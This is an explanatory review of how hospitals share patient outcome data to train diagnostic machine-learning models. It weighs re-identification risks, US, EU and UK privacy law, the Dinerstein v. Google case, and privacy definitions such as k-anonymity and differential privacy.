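# Patient privacy and the training of clinical machine learning models: what sharing outcome data gains, risks and costs

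## What hospitals share to train diagnostic models, and what can go wrong

A diagnostic model is a program that uses what doctors know about a patient now to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers build these models with machine learning, in which a program processes many past records with known answers and adjusts itself until its estimates fit those answers. The answers are outcome data, which are records of what happened to a patient, such as a diagnosis, a readmission, a death or a response to treatment. Hospitals have large amounts of this data because they collect it while treating people. Training a model on it is a secondary use, meaning a use other than treating the patient the record describes. Larger and more varied collections tend to produce better models, but each extra copy of a record also increases the chance that a stranger will read it.

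### One patient's record

Margaret Doyle, an invented patient, is a 62-year-old former smoker. On 3 March 2025 she goes to hospital with a cough. She has a chest radiograph and blood tests, and the radiologist reports finding nothing wrong. The cough clears up. On 6 November, eight months later, a biopsy shows lung cancer, and a diagnosis code for it goes into her record.

Doyle's March radiograph looked much like thousands of others. The November diagnosis turns it into a training example of a chest in which cancer may already have been growing. Radiologists seldom get this lesson from their own work. *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* points out that they may read thousands of radiographs in a career and rarely know what became of the patients a decade later. A dataset labeled from radiologists' reports instead would mark Doyle's image as normal, and a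 model trained on it would learn to reproduce the radiologist's reading.

Her case has a real counterpart in *Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Model to Predict Lung Cancer Risk* (Raghu, Walia and colleagues, 2022), which tested CXR-LC, a model that scores lung cancer risk from a radiograph, age, sex and whether the person currently smokes. The researchers used radiographs taken in 2013 or 2014 of 14,737 outpatients with a history of smoking in the Mass General Brigham hospital system in the US, and looked for lung cancer over the next six years. They counted a diagnosis only if its code appeared more than once and they could confirm it in clinic notes, discharge summaries and pathology reports. They found 361 cases, or 2.4% of the patients. Among patients whose smoking histories were complete enough to apply the 2022 Medicare rules on who qualifies for screening, 216 developed cancer.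 The model flagged 204 of them and the rules flagged 88. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the model flagged three-quarters of this group and the rules flagged 18%, but the model also did at least as well as the rules in a calculation that weighed cancers caught against needless scans.

This test could not have been done with the radiographs alone. Someone had to read the patients' notes and pathology reports, and the ethics board waived the need for their consent. The same would be true for Doyle. A stranger could make little of her March radiograph, but an employer or insurer would understand her November diagnosis at once. The diagnosis is the part of her record she has most reason to keep private, and it is also what makes the record useful to a developer.

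### Taking her name off

Doyle's name, address and hospital number are direct identifiers, the details in the record that identify her by themselves. Her birth date, postcode and visit date are quasi-identifiers, which identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. Many women live in her postcode, but perhaps only one of them has her birth date and had a chest radiograph on 3 March.

De-identification means removing or altering such details, but the term doesn't imply any particular level of safety. One widely used method is the Safe Harbor list in the US health privacy rule, HIPAA. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, sets out the list's 18 kinds of identifier, which include names, any part of the postcode after its first three digits, and every part of a date except the year. With these removed, Doyle's radiograph and her cancer are both dated only "2025", so a developer cannot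 tell whether they were eight months or eight days apart. Shifting all her dates by the same number of days would hide the real dates and keep the gap. HHS concedes that de-identification can limit the usefulness of data, and that the remaining risk of identification is very small but "not zero".

Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with a code. Doyle becomes patient 20417, and the hospital keeps the key that links 20417 back to Doyle. Sharing outcome data without such a key is difficult, because a hospital that shares the radiograph in the spring needs a way to attach the November diagnosis to the right image. The hospital then has to protect the key as well.

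Data are anonymous only when nobody can identify a person in them by means reasonably likely to be used. According to SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* (2025), the UK regulator's guidance puts anonymised data outside data protection law, while pseudonymised data can still be traced to a person. The exact legal line differs by country. The statement that 361 of 14,737 patients developed lung cancer is anonymous under any definition. It is much less clear whether a row holding Doyle's full radiograph, blood results and diagnosis can ever be anonymous, and the answer depends on the kind of data.

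### What codes, notes, images and signals can reveal

Coded records are the tables of diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and test results that hospitals keep for care and billing. *Re-identification potential of structured health data* cites a study of one hospital in which 96% of patients had a set of diagnosis codes that no other patient shared. An attacker still needs to know something about a patient to identify their record, but may not need to know much. *Enabling Genomic-Phenomic Association Discovery without Sacrificing Anonymity* gives an example in which someone who knows that a patient has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure finds the only record with both codes and learns from it that the patient also has lupus.

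Blood test records can also be linked without names. In *Record linkage without patient identifiers*, Shumba, Bor and colleagues (2025) joined two South African HIV databases by matching specimen barcodes where these existed, and otherwise the test result, its date, the clinic, the patient's sex, and the month and year of birth. They linked 86% of patients, and 95% of the matches on exact values were correct when checked against the barcodes. They present the method as a way to protect privacy because no researcher handled a name, and for their purpose it was. But it also means that a dated test result, with a few ordinary details, comes close to being an identifier for anyone who holds a second copy of that result.

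Free-text notes contain details that the tables leave out, including remarks about family, work and other hospitals. Software can strip identifiers from these notes, but it tends to work less well on notes from a new source. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network trained on one set of notes that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, where older dictionary-based tools found 97%. Software is especially likely to miss local shorthand. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, including hospital abbreviations and building names. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all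 of them to be genuine identifiers. Published removal rates therefore call for some caution, because they assume that the annotators marked every identifier.

The anatomy shown in a medical image can identify the patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest radiographs show the same person, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. On 100,000 test pairs from patients not in its training data, half of them true matches, an early version was right 95% of the time, and it still recognised 86% of true pairs taken twelve years apart. The network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, which no one can remove without ruining the radiograph. An attacker who already had a named image of a patient could search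 a public collection for that patient's other images and read the diagnoses attached to them. The best version of the network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so comparing one image with the whole collection would give about 2,000 false matches. But when the researchers ranked images by similarity instead, the top one belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time.

Signals are recordings over time, such as heart tracings, glucose readings and sleep studies. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, matched heart tracings to known people with 85% accuracy. But they had only 109 participants, and they took the attacker's samples from the same public collections that the attack searched, which is easier than matching a smartwatch recording to a hospital one. Even so, the attack wrongly identified 15.6% of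 strangers as known people. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, propose the term "pseudo-reidentification" for results like this, where a program singles out a person's pattern but nobody can learn the name without another source. They find it in glucose readings and retinal photographs as well.

A signal can also disclose an illness that no doctor has yet found. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* describes a model trained on sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. The model predicted 130 later conditions, including dementia and heart failure, from a single night of sleep, so people who share a sleep recording also share information about their risk of future illness.

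### From the hospital to the working model

The hospital extracts Doyle's record, removes identifiers and releases it in a file. A developer stores the file and trains a model on it. Other hospitals then install the model, and other developers may adapt it or reuse the data for a new purpose.

Personal information can be left in a dataset by mistake. In 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health cancelled the release of 100,000 chest radiographs two days before publication because the images still contained personal information, according to Packhäuser and colleagues. Even a file without such mistakes can harm patients later if someone links it to a source that did not exist when the hospital released it.

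A more ordinary risk is that hackers break into the computers that hold the records. MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* cites an official US count of 747 health data breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. Most of the breaches were hacking or other IT incidents. The count covers all health information, so it doesn't measure how often thieves take research files.

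The trained model is a third point of exposure, since it may retain traces of single patients after the developer has deleted the file. In research described by MIT News, models trained on de-identified records leaked more about a patient the more the attacker already knew. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues that this limits the practical risk, because an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen of Doyle's blood tests already has most of the information the attack could reveal. Membership inference, a weaker attack, aims only to determine whether her record was in the training data.

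Developers often share embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts images into, instead of the images themselves. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that embeddings from most of the brain-scan models it tested could be used to re-identify patients, although nobody had trained the models to recognise people. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, argue that risk accumulates as institutions exchange models and build on one another's, which would make a privacy check on the first release weak evidence that later releases are safe.

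### Four different harms

Most privacy research measures one harm, re-identification, in which somebody works out that record 20417 is Margaret Doyle's. This alone may do her little harm. In *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026) tried to construct cases in which a published table of laboratory values hurts a participant. They concluded that the person must be identifiable, the attacker must learn something new from the table, and the new fact must be capable of causing a real disadvantage. They judge it highly unlikely that routine results would meet all three conditions, but much easier for rare or stigmatising ones to do so. This is a thought experiment by a journal's editors, not a measurement, but the conditions are useful for checking any claim that re-identification is in itself an injury.

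An attacker can infer a patient's diagnosis without identifying which record is hers, which makes this a separate harm from re-identification. If the attacker narrows the search to five records and all five patients have lung cancer, the attacker knows that she has it too. In a hypothetical case from Rahimian and colleagues, an insurer learns that a patient's risk of stroke is 2 percentage points higher than normal, estimates that a stroke would cost $30,000, and adds $600 to the premium.

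The records that criminals steal from a hospital usually still have patients' names on them, so the thieves don't need to infer anything. They can demand a ransom from the hospital or the patient. De-identifying the research copy doesn't protect the original records, but it limits what a thief can get from the developer.

Doyle's scan could also be used in ways she would have refused. She might object to a company profiting from it, or to an insurer training a pricing model on it, even if nobody could identify her. Better anonymisation does not address that objection and can make it harder to act on, because a hospital that has destroyed the key linking her to her record can no longer find the record to withdraw it. In *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops with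 patients, clinicians and developers in the Netherlands. Meaningful consent and re-identification came up as separate concerns.

### What the data are good for

The benefit to weigh against these harms is utility, which here means how well the resulting model works. Developers usually report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect model has 100%. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, not what share of flagged patients are ill. That share also depends on how common the disease is and where the threshold is set. For example, of the patients with full smoking histories whom CXR-LC flagged, 4.4% developed lung cancer within six years.

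AUROC can also measure an attacker's success, as the chance that a matching program rates two images of one person as more alike than images of two different people. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) altered the radiographs in ChestX-ray14 by replacing the features that carry identity with a blend from two other patients. The attacker's AUROC for matching separate scans of the same patient fell from 97.4% to 79.1%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. A diagnostic model trained on the altered images had an AUROC of 78.6% on real images, compared with 81.2% for a model trained on the originals.

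An average can hide a loss of performance for small groups. In the same experiment, performance fell more for emphysema than for most findings, and the test set included only 28 patients with hernia, too few to tell whether the apparent loss was real. Small demographic groups present the same problem. Raghu and colleagues had 1,051 Black patients in their cohort; at the overall rate of 2.4%, about 25 of them would have developed lung cancer, which is a small number for judging a model. Developers most need more records of rare cases, but attackers can also identify those patients most easily.

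The last part of utility is transfer, which is whether a model still works in a hospital that did not supply its training data. CXR-LC passed a fair test of this, since its developers had trained it on data from trial volunteers at ten other US sites. Mulshine and Pyenson (2026) write in *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* that most tools were trained or tested on only hundreds of images, often from a single academic hospital. They want hospitals to make scans and later outcomes available to researchers continuously, partly because collections become outdated. One trial archive of 48,547 chest scans, begun in 2002, is already obsolete for many studies. They argue for sharing but do not test it. If they are right that collections become outdated, a hospital cannot settle the privacy question with one careful release.

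No single kind of evidence covers all of this. An attack test measures whether one attacker with particular knowledge succeeds, and a mathematical guarantee limits what any attacker could learn from a computation. Neither shows whether Doyle would have agreed. Accuracy experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when privacy protection is added, but not how much harm the protection prevents. Breach records cover only thefts that somebody noticed and reported. Surveys and opt-out figures show what patients want, and the law determines what a hospital may do with the file.

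## Legal rules: which records count as identifiable and when consent is needed

Before sharing Margaret Doyle's record, a hospital must decide whether it still counts as information about an identifiable person. If it does, the hospital needs a lawful reason to share it. Doyle's consent is one such reason, but US, EU and UK law also allow some research on identifiable records without consent. Developers rely heavily on these exceptions because asking every patient is rarely feasible with very large collections, as Meeder and Doerr (2025) point out in *Our Theater of Anonymity*.

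### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, any doctor or hospital that bills electronically, and contractors who handle patient information for them. If a hospital de-identifies a record by either of the rule's two methods, the rule no longer restricts what anyone does with it, and HHS doesn't require the recipient to sign an agreement.

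Safe Harbor is the simpler method. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of detail about the patient and about her relatives, employers and household:

- names, telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
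- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, and full-face photographs or comparable images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

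A hospital also fails Safe Harbor if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. One of HHS's examples is a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Knowing about published re-identification research doesn't count, though. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple and doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. A hospital could therefore know that Packhäuser and colleagues matched chest radiographs to patients and still release Doyle's under Safe Harbor.

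It is unclear whether the list includes the radiograph itself. The rule mentions fingerprints and faces but not lungs or ribs. However, the last item covers any unique identifying characteristic, and Packhäuser and colleagues' results suggest that a ribcage may be one.

Under the other method, expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient from the file and other reasonably available information is "very small", and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small", requires no particular qualification, and does not say how many patients must share the same combination of details.

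The expert considers how stable a detail is, who could find it next to a name, and how much it narrows down whose record it is. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit postcode is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode is unique for more than half. A blood glucose result is less useful to an attacker because it changes from test to test and rarely appears outside health care. The price of other data also affects the risk. According to HHS, North Carolina's voter list is free and Wisconsin's costs over $15,000, so an expert may judge the same file riskier in North Carolina.

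Expert determination suits outcome data better than Safe Harbor does, because an expert can approve a file that keeps the time between Doyle's radiograph and her diagnosis. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval, since new data sources may make identification easier. HHS does not require an expiry date, and setting one does not recover files the hospital has already released.

Under either method, the hospital can keep a key linking patient 20417 to Doyle and use it to add her later results. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must not derive the code from her personal details or share the key.

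### Using identifiable records without consent in the US

If a project needs identifiable records, the hospital can ask an ethics board or a privacy board to waive the patients' authorization. A privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the research sponsor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets three conditions for a waiver. First, the project must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse. Second, the work must be impracticable without the waiver, and third, it must be impracticable without the identifiable information. The conditions do not require the board to consider whether patients would have agreed if asked.

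HIPAA also permits hospitals to share a partly de-identified form of records called a limited data set. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and most other direct identifiers, but may leave in full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. It can share the data for research without consent or a waiver if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. Unlike de-identified data, a limited data set is still protected health information under HIPAA.

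The Common Rule, a separate set of federal ethics rules for federally funded research on people, has no list of identifiers. According to Meeder and Doerr, ethics boards treat data as identifiable if it would quickly reveal to a researcher who the participants are, as a name or home address would. A 2017 revision exempted much secondary research from the Common Rule's ethics review and consent requirements where HIPAA already regulates the use. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, argued in its *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4) the “HIPAA Exemption”* that the exemption should cover two hospitals working together, since HIPAA binds both. But the exemption's drafters had chosen not to extend it to disclosures in general, because records sent to an organisation outside HIPAA lose HIPAA's protection.

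Many AI developers are not covered by HIPAA. A company that receives Doyle's record for its own research, rather than as the hospital's contractor, is bound only by its contracts and other laws. The maker of a fitness app that records her heartbeat directly usually isn't covered either. Rahimian and colleagues list some laws that partly fill this gap, including a Federal Trade Commission rule that requires many health apps to report breaches, and state laws on biometric data in California, Washington and Illinois.

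In January 2025 HHS also proposed stricter security requirements for electronic patient records, including encryption and multi-factor login. HHS's website still lists this as a proposal. The change would make hospitals' systems harder to break into but would not apply to de-identified files, which HIPAA doesn't cover.

### Dinerstein v. Google

A lawsuit over records from the University of Chicago shows how hard it is for a patient to challenge this kind of sharing in court. The university gave Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated from January 2010 to June 2016, so that Google could train models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The records had no names but included dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued both organisations on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could identify patients by comparing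 the dates with location data from their phones, but did not allege that Google had done so.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which HHS and state attorneys general enforce. Dinerstein therefore argued that the university had broken a contract, because its admission form promised to follow federal law. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted part of this argument. The file appeared to meet the rules for a limited data set, but HIPAA also requires written permission for a sale of protected health information. The university had received a perpetual license to use Google's trained models in its noncommercial research in exchange for the records. Pallmeyer held that a sale need not involve money and that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged one. The contract claim still failed because Dinerstein had not shown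 any financial loss.

On appeal, the case failed at an earlier step. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning that he had not suffered the kind of concrete injury that allows someone to sue in federal court. According to Midpage's summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), a broken promise was not enough without further harm, and the risk of re-identification was too speculative because Google had agreed not to identify anyone and had not tried to. Dinerstein also could not base an injury on what the university gained.

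Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), a law firm's commentary, calls the decision a major win for privacy compliance officers, but the appeals court did not decide whether the university had complied with HIPAA. It left open whether exchanging identifiable records for free use of the resulting model is a sale, which is the question that matters most for other hospitals. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) reports that the claim failed because the records had been stripped of identifying details. Names and addresses had been removed, but the file still had exact dates of service, which Safe Harbor forbids.

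### The EU test depends on who holds the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a general test instead of a list like Safe Harbor's. Data are personal if they relate to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". Recital 26 lists cost, time and available technology among the factors for judging which means are reasonably likely. An unchanged file can therefore become personal data as technology improves.

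Health data get extra protection under Article 9, which bans their use unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and others cover medical care, public health and scientific research. The research exception requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation and depends on EU or national law, so a hospital in one member state may need consent for a study that a hospital in another can run without it.

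For years lawyers disagreed about whether coded data are personal data for a recipient who has no key. The Court of Justice addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent 1,104 comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Some commenters complained to the EU institutions' data protection supervisor that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

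The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. If the coding really prevents Deloitte from identifying who wrote the comments, even by combining them with other information, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the organisation that collects people's data must tell them who will receive it, so the court judged that duty from the agency's position. The agency had the key, and it had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

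The court was applying the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. If a hospital sends Doyle's coded record to a developer, the record may be anonymous for the developer, but it remains personal data for the hospital, which still needs a legal basis for sharing it and has to tell patients about the developer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it goes well beyond the court's decisions. The proposal can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. It would change little for a hospital that keeps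 the key, but a developer that receives coded records could more easily treat them as anonymous and pass them on.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

Because a trained model may retain traces of patients, the model itself could count as personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract training data about a person from the model itself is insignificant, and so is the chance that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Both conditions take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

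The board expects developers to show evidence, such as how they chose and reduced the training data and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference, but it does not set a passing score. A model that only a few hospitals can query may face fewer realistic attacks than one that anybody can download, so publishing a model could change whether it counts as anonymous.

The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If a developer later makes such a model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use, even though the training broke the law. Regulators can still penalise the original training. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that installs it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

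The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on high-risk systems, including checks on the quality and possible biases of their training data. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The AI Act does not change which patient records count as personal data.

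### The European Health Data Space

The EU has also passed a law meant to make secondary use easier. The European Health Data Space regulation took effect in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, and for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from 2031. A developer who wanted records like Doyle's from a hospital in the EU would then go through these steps:

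1. The developer finds the dataset in a public catalogue and applies to the country's health data access body. The application must explain the purpose and why the project needs these data. Training and testing medical AI is a permitted purpose, but advertising and setting insurance terms are not.
2. The access body has three months to decide, and can take three more. If it grants a permit, the hospital must supply the data, normally within three months. The hospital cannot refuse just because it would prefer to keep the records to itself.
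3. The developer receives anonymous data if these are enough for the project. Otherwise the data are pseudonymised, and the developer doesn't get the key.
4. The developer works inside a secure research environment, a controlled computer system from which only non-personal data may leave. Trying to identify patients is illegal.

The law does not require patients' consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits the access body has already granted, so Doyle could not withdraw her record from a project already under way. Member states may also let public bodies use opted-out patients' records for certain important public purposes.

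The fourth step could cause trouble for developers because the trained model, which they most want to take out of the secure environment, may itself contain personal data under Opinion 28/2024. If it does, the access body would have to keep it inside. Developers may therefore have to test whether their models leak personal data before they can take them to a hospital. The GDPR alone does not clearly require this test at that stage.

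### The UK adds a duty of confidence

The UK kept the GDPR's test of identifiability when it left the EU. EU rulings such as *EDPS v SRB* no longer bind UK courts, but the UK regulator had already accepted in its 2025 guidance that a file could be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for a recipient.

UK hospitals also have a duty of confidence, which judges developed separately from data protection law. Doctors can share Doyle's record with the people treating her because her consent is implied. For other purposes, they generally need her explicit consent, unless the law requires them to share the record or the public interest is strong enough to override the duty. In England and Wales, researchers can also apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 to have the duty set aside for a particular project. An independent group advises on each application and considers whether the researchers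 could reasonably ask for consent or use anonymous data instead. In England, patients can opt out of most such uses.

A project can comply with data protection law and still breach confidence. The GDPR's research exception, for instance, does not permit a hospital to disclose what Doyle told her doctor. Anonymised information is easier to share. In the *Source Informatics* case in 1999, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach confidence by passing anonymised prescription data to a company without the patients' consent.

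Control of the records is also divided within the UK's National Health Service. Each general practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The practice's partners decide what to share and on what terms, and their computer suppliers must follow their instructions. A developer might need agreements with hundreds of practices to learn what happened to thousands of patients after they left hospital.

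This may change under a Health Bill introduced in May 2026, which proposes a Single Patient Record combining general practice, hospital, mental health and social care information. Ali, a trainee GP writing in October when the bill was still a proposal, supports joining up records for treatment but objects that the bill would shift control from clinicians to politicians. The bill's effect on research would depend on who decides about secondary use of the combined record.

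General practices may have less control over what happens to their patient records than the law gives them. Ali cites the charity Medact, which says analysts at some regional health bodies report having instructions to load general practice data onto local versions of the Federated Data Platform, software that connects NHS data for planning and operations. The practices have reportedly not given explicit consent, and the instructions rely on vague wording in existing agreements. This is an allegation from a campaigning group, reported in an opinion piece.

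### One file under each set of rules

Suppose the hospital prepares a file on Doyle with her age, the first three digits of her postcode, her chest radiograph and her cancer diagnosis. It shifts all her dates by the same secret number of days. It keeps the key and sends the file to a developer that has no other information about her.

| Rules | Is the file identifiable? | Does the hospital need her consent? |
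|---|---|---|
| US, Safe Harbor | Unclear, because of the shifted dates and the radiograph | No, if the file passes |
| US, expert determination | No, if an expert finds the risk very small | No |
| US, limited data set | Yes, legally | No, but the developer must sign an agreement |
| EU, GDPR | Yes for the hospital; perhaps not for the developer | Depends on the legal basis and national law |
| EU, Health Data Space (from 2029) | Yes, if pseudonymised | No, but she can opt out |
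| UK | Yes for the hospital; perhaps not for the developer | Not if the file is anonymous for the developer; otherwise yes, unless an exception applies |

Safe Harbor allows her age and three-digit postcode, provided that enough people live in the area. The shifted dates may not be allowed, even though they are no longer the real dates of her care. HHS does not let hospitals release "parts or derivatives" of listed identifiers under Safe Harbor, and a date moved by 90 days is arguably a derivative. A careful hospital would remove the dates or hire an expert. The same file might be riskier in the UK, where the first three characters of a postcode usually cover far fewer people than the first three digits do in the US.

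US and European rules differ most clearly in how they treat the key to the coded file. Under HIPAA, the hospital can keep the key and still treat the file as de-identified. In the EU and the UK, the file remains personal data for the hospital as long as the hospital can link it to Doyle.

The radiograph matters most when the hospital shares the file, because the risk of identification depends on who receives it. A small developer with no other patient data is unlikely to have a named radiograph of Doyle to compare with it, while a company that also stores images for hospitals might. If the hospital published the file on the open web, anybody with a named image could try to match it, and anyone applying the European test would have to consider all of those people. Regulators elsewhere have also accepted that scans can fall outside privacy law. Australia's regulator did so in 2025 for scans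 that the imaging company I-MED had shared with a developer.

None of these answers measures how likely someone is to identify Doyle. A hospital can satisfy Safe Harbor without testing whether an attacker could re-identify its patients, and two experts may mean different numbers by a "very small" risk. Legal status can also overstate the risk, since a coded file is personal data for an EU hospital that holds the key even if no outsider could realistically identify anyone in it.

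Meeder and Doerr argue that the legal standard has become a "theater of anonymity", because almost all data can now be re-identified. They want ethics boards to focus less on identifiers and more on finding out what the affected communities want, since some people with rare diseases would accept a loss of privacy in return for research. They make a good case that a list of identifiers is a poor guide to risk, but they do not measure the risk. Measuring it requires trying to identify the patients in a file that complies with the law, or proving a limit on what any attacker could learn from the file.

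## Mathematical results: what privacy guarantees promise

Computer scientists have looked for definitions of privacy that they can prove a data release meets, so that a hospital doesn't have to guess who will attack the data. The older definitions, k-anonymity and l-diversity, apply to the released table, while differential privacy, the standard in current research, applies to the computation that produces the release.

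### k-anonymity and l-diversity

Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. A hospital can usually achieve this by making details coarser. Suppose Doyle's hospital wants to publish six records and treats age and postcode as the quasi-identifiers:

| Patient | Age | Postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Published diagnosis |
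|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 62 | 60614 | 60–69 | 6061* | Lung cancer |
| B | 65 | 60618 | 60–69 | 6061* | Lung cancer |
| C | 68 | 60611 | 60–69 | 6061* | Lung cancer |
| D | 41 | 60637 | 40–49 | 6063* | Asthma |
| E | 44 | 60632 | 40–49 | 6063* | Pneumonia |
| F | 47 | 60639 | 40–49 | 6063* | Heart failure |

The hospital publishes only the last three columns. Every row now shares its age band and partial postcode with two others, so the table is 3-anonymous. A neighbour who knows Doyle's age and postcode can narrow her record to the first three rows but no further. However, all three patients have lung cancer, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis anyway.

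Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and estimate how often it would work. They imagine 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. All five patients would share a diagnosis by chance in about one group in 81, exposing about 740 people. Real diagnoses depend on age, and some are far more common than others, so the true number would probably be higher.

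Their remedy, l-diversity, also requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive detail. In the simplest version, this means l different diagnoses. The hospital could reach l = 4 by merging all six patients into one group, aged 40–69 with postcode 606**. The neighbour would then know only that half the group has lung cancer. But a developer could no longer see from the table that only the older patients had lung cancer, which is the kind of pattern a diagnostic model needs.

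The neighbour may also know things that aren't in the table. If she knows that Doyle has never had asthma, pneumonia or heart failure, only lung cancer remains. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007) gives a similar example with a 5-anonymous hospital table. The attacker first puts the chance that a man named Ed has lung cancer at two in five, but can be certain of his diagnosis after ruling out two other diseases. With a higher l, the attacker has to rule out more diseases, but the hospital cannot know how many she has already ruled out.

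A second release can do the same damage. In an example from *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008), an employer knows Alice's age and postcode, and that she recently visited two hospitals. One hospital's table has four records that could be hers and the other's has six. Each group contains at least three different conditions, but AIDS is the only one in both, so the employer can infer that she has it. Ganta and colleagues ran this attack on two census databases and found that k-anonymity, l-diversity and a related method called t-closeness were all vulnerable. They point out that these methods weren't designed for people who appear in several independent releases. But patients often do, and one hospital can't control what another publishes.

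k-anonymity also relies on the hospital knowing which details are quasi-identifiers. Sweeney states this as an assumption and accepts that a hospital that gets it wrong will release a less anonymous table than it intended. The assumption is hard to meet for full medical records. An attacker can use one diagnosis to find a record and then read the others, so diagnoses are both quasi-identifiers and secrets. And nobody can coarsen Doyle's ribcage until it matches two other patients' without ruining the radiograph.

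### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the need to list what an attacker might know. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of their 2006 paper, compare what happens when a computation includes a person's record with what happens when it doesn't. In the form that most medical studies use, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

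Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing Doyle's record cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The computation has to involve chance, because otherwise adding a record could change the result with certainty.

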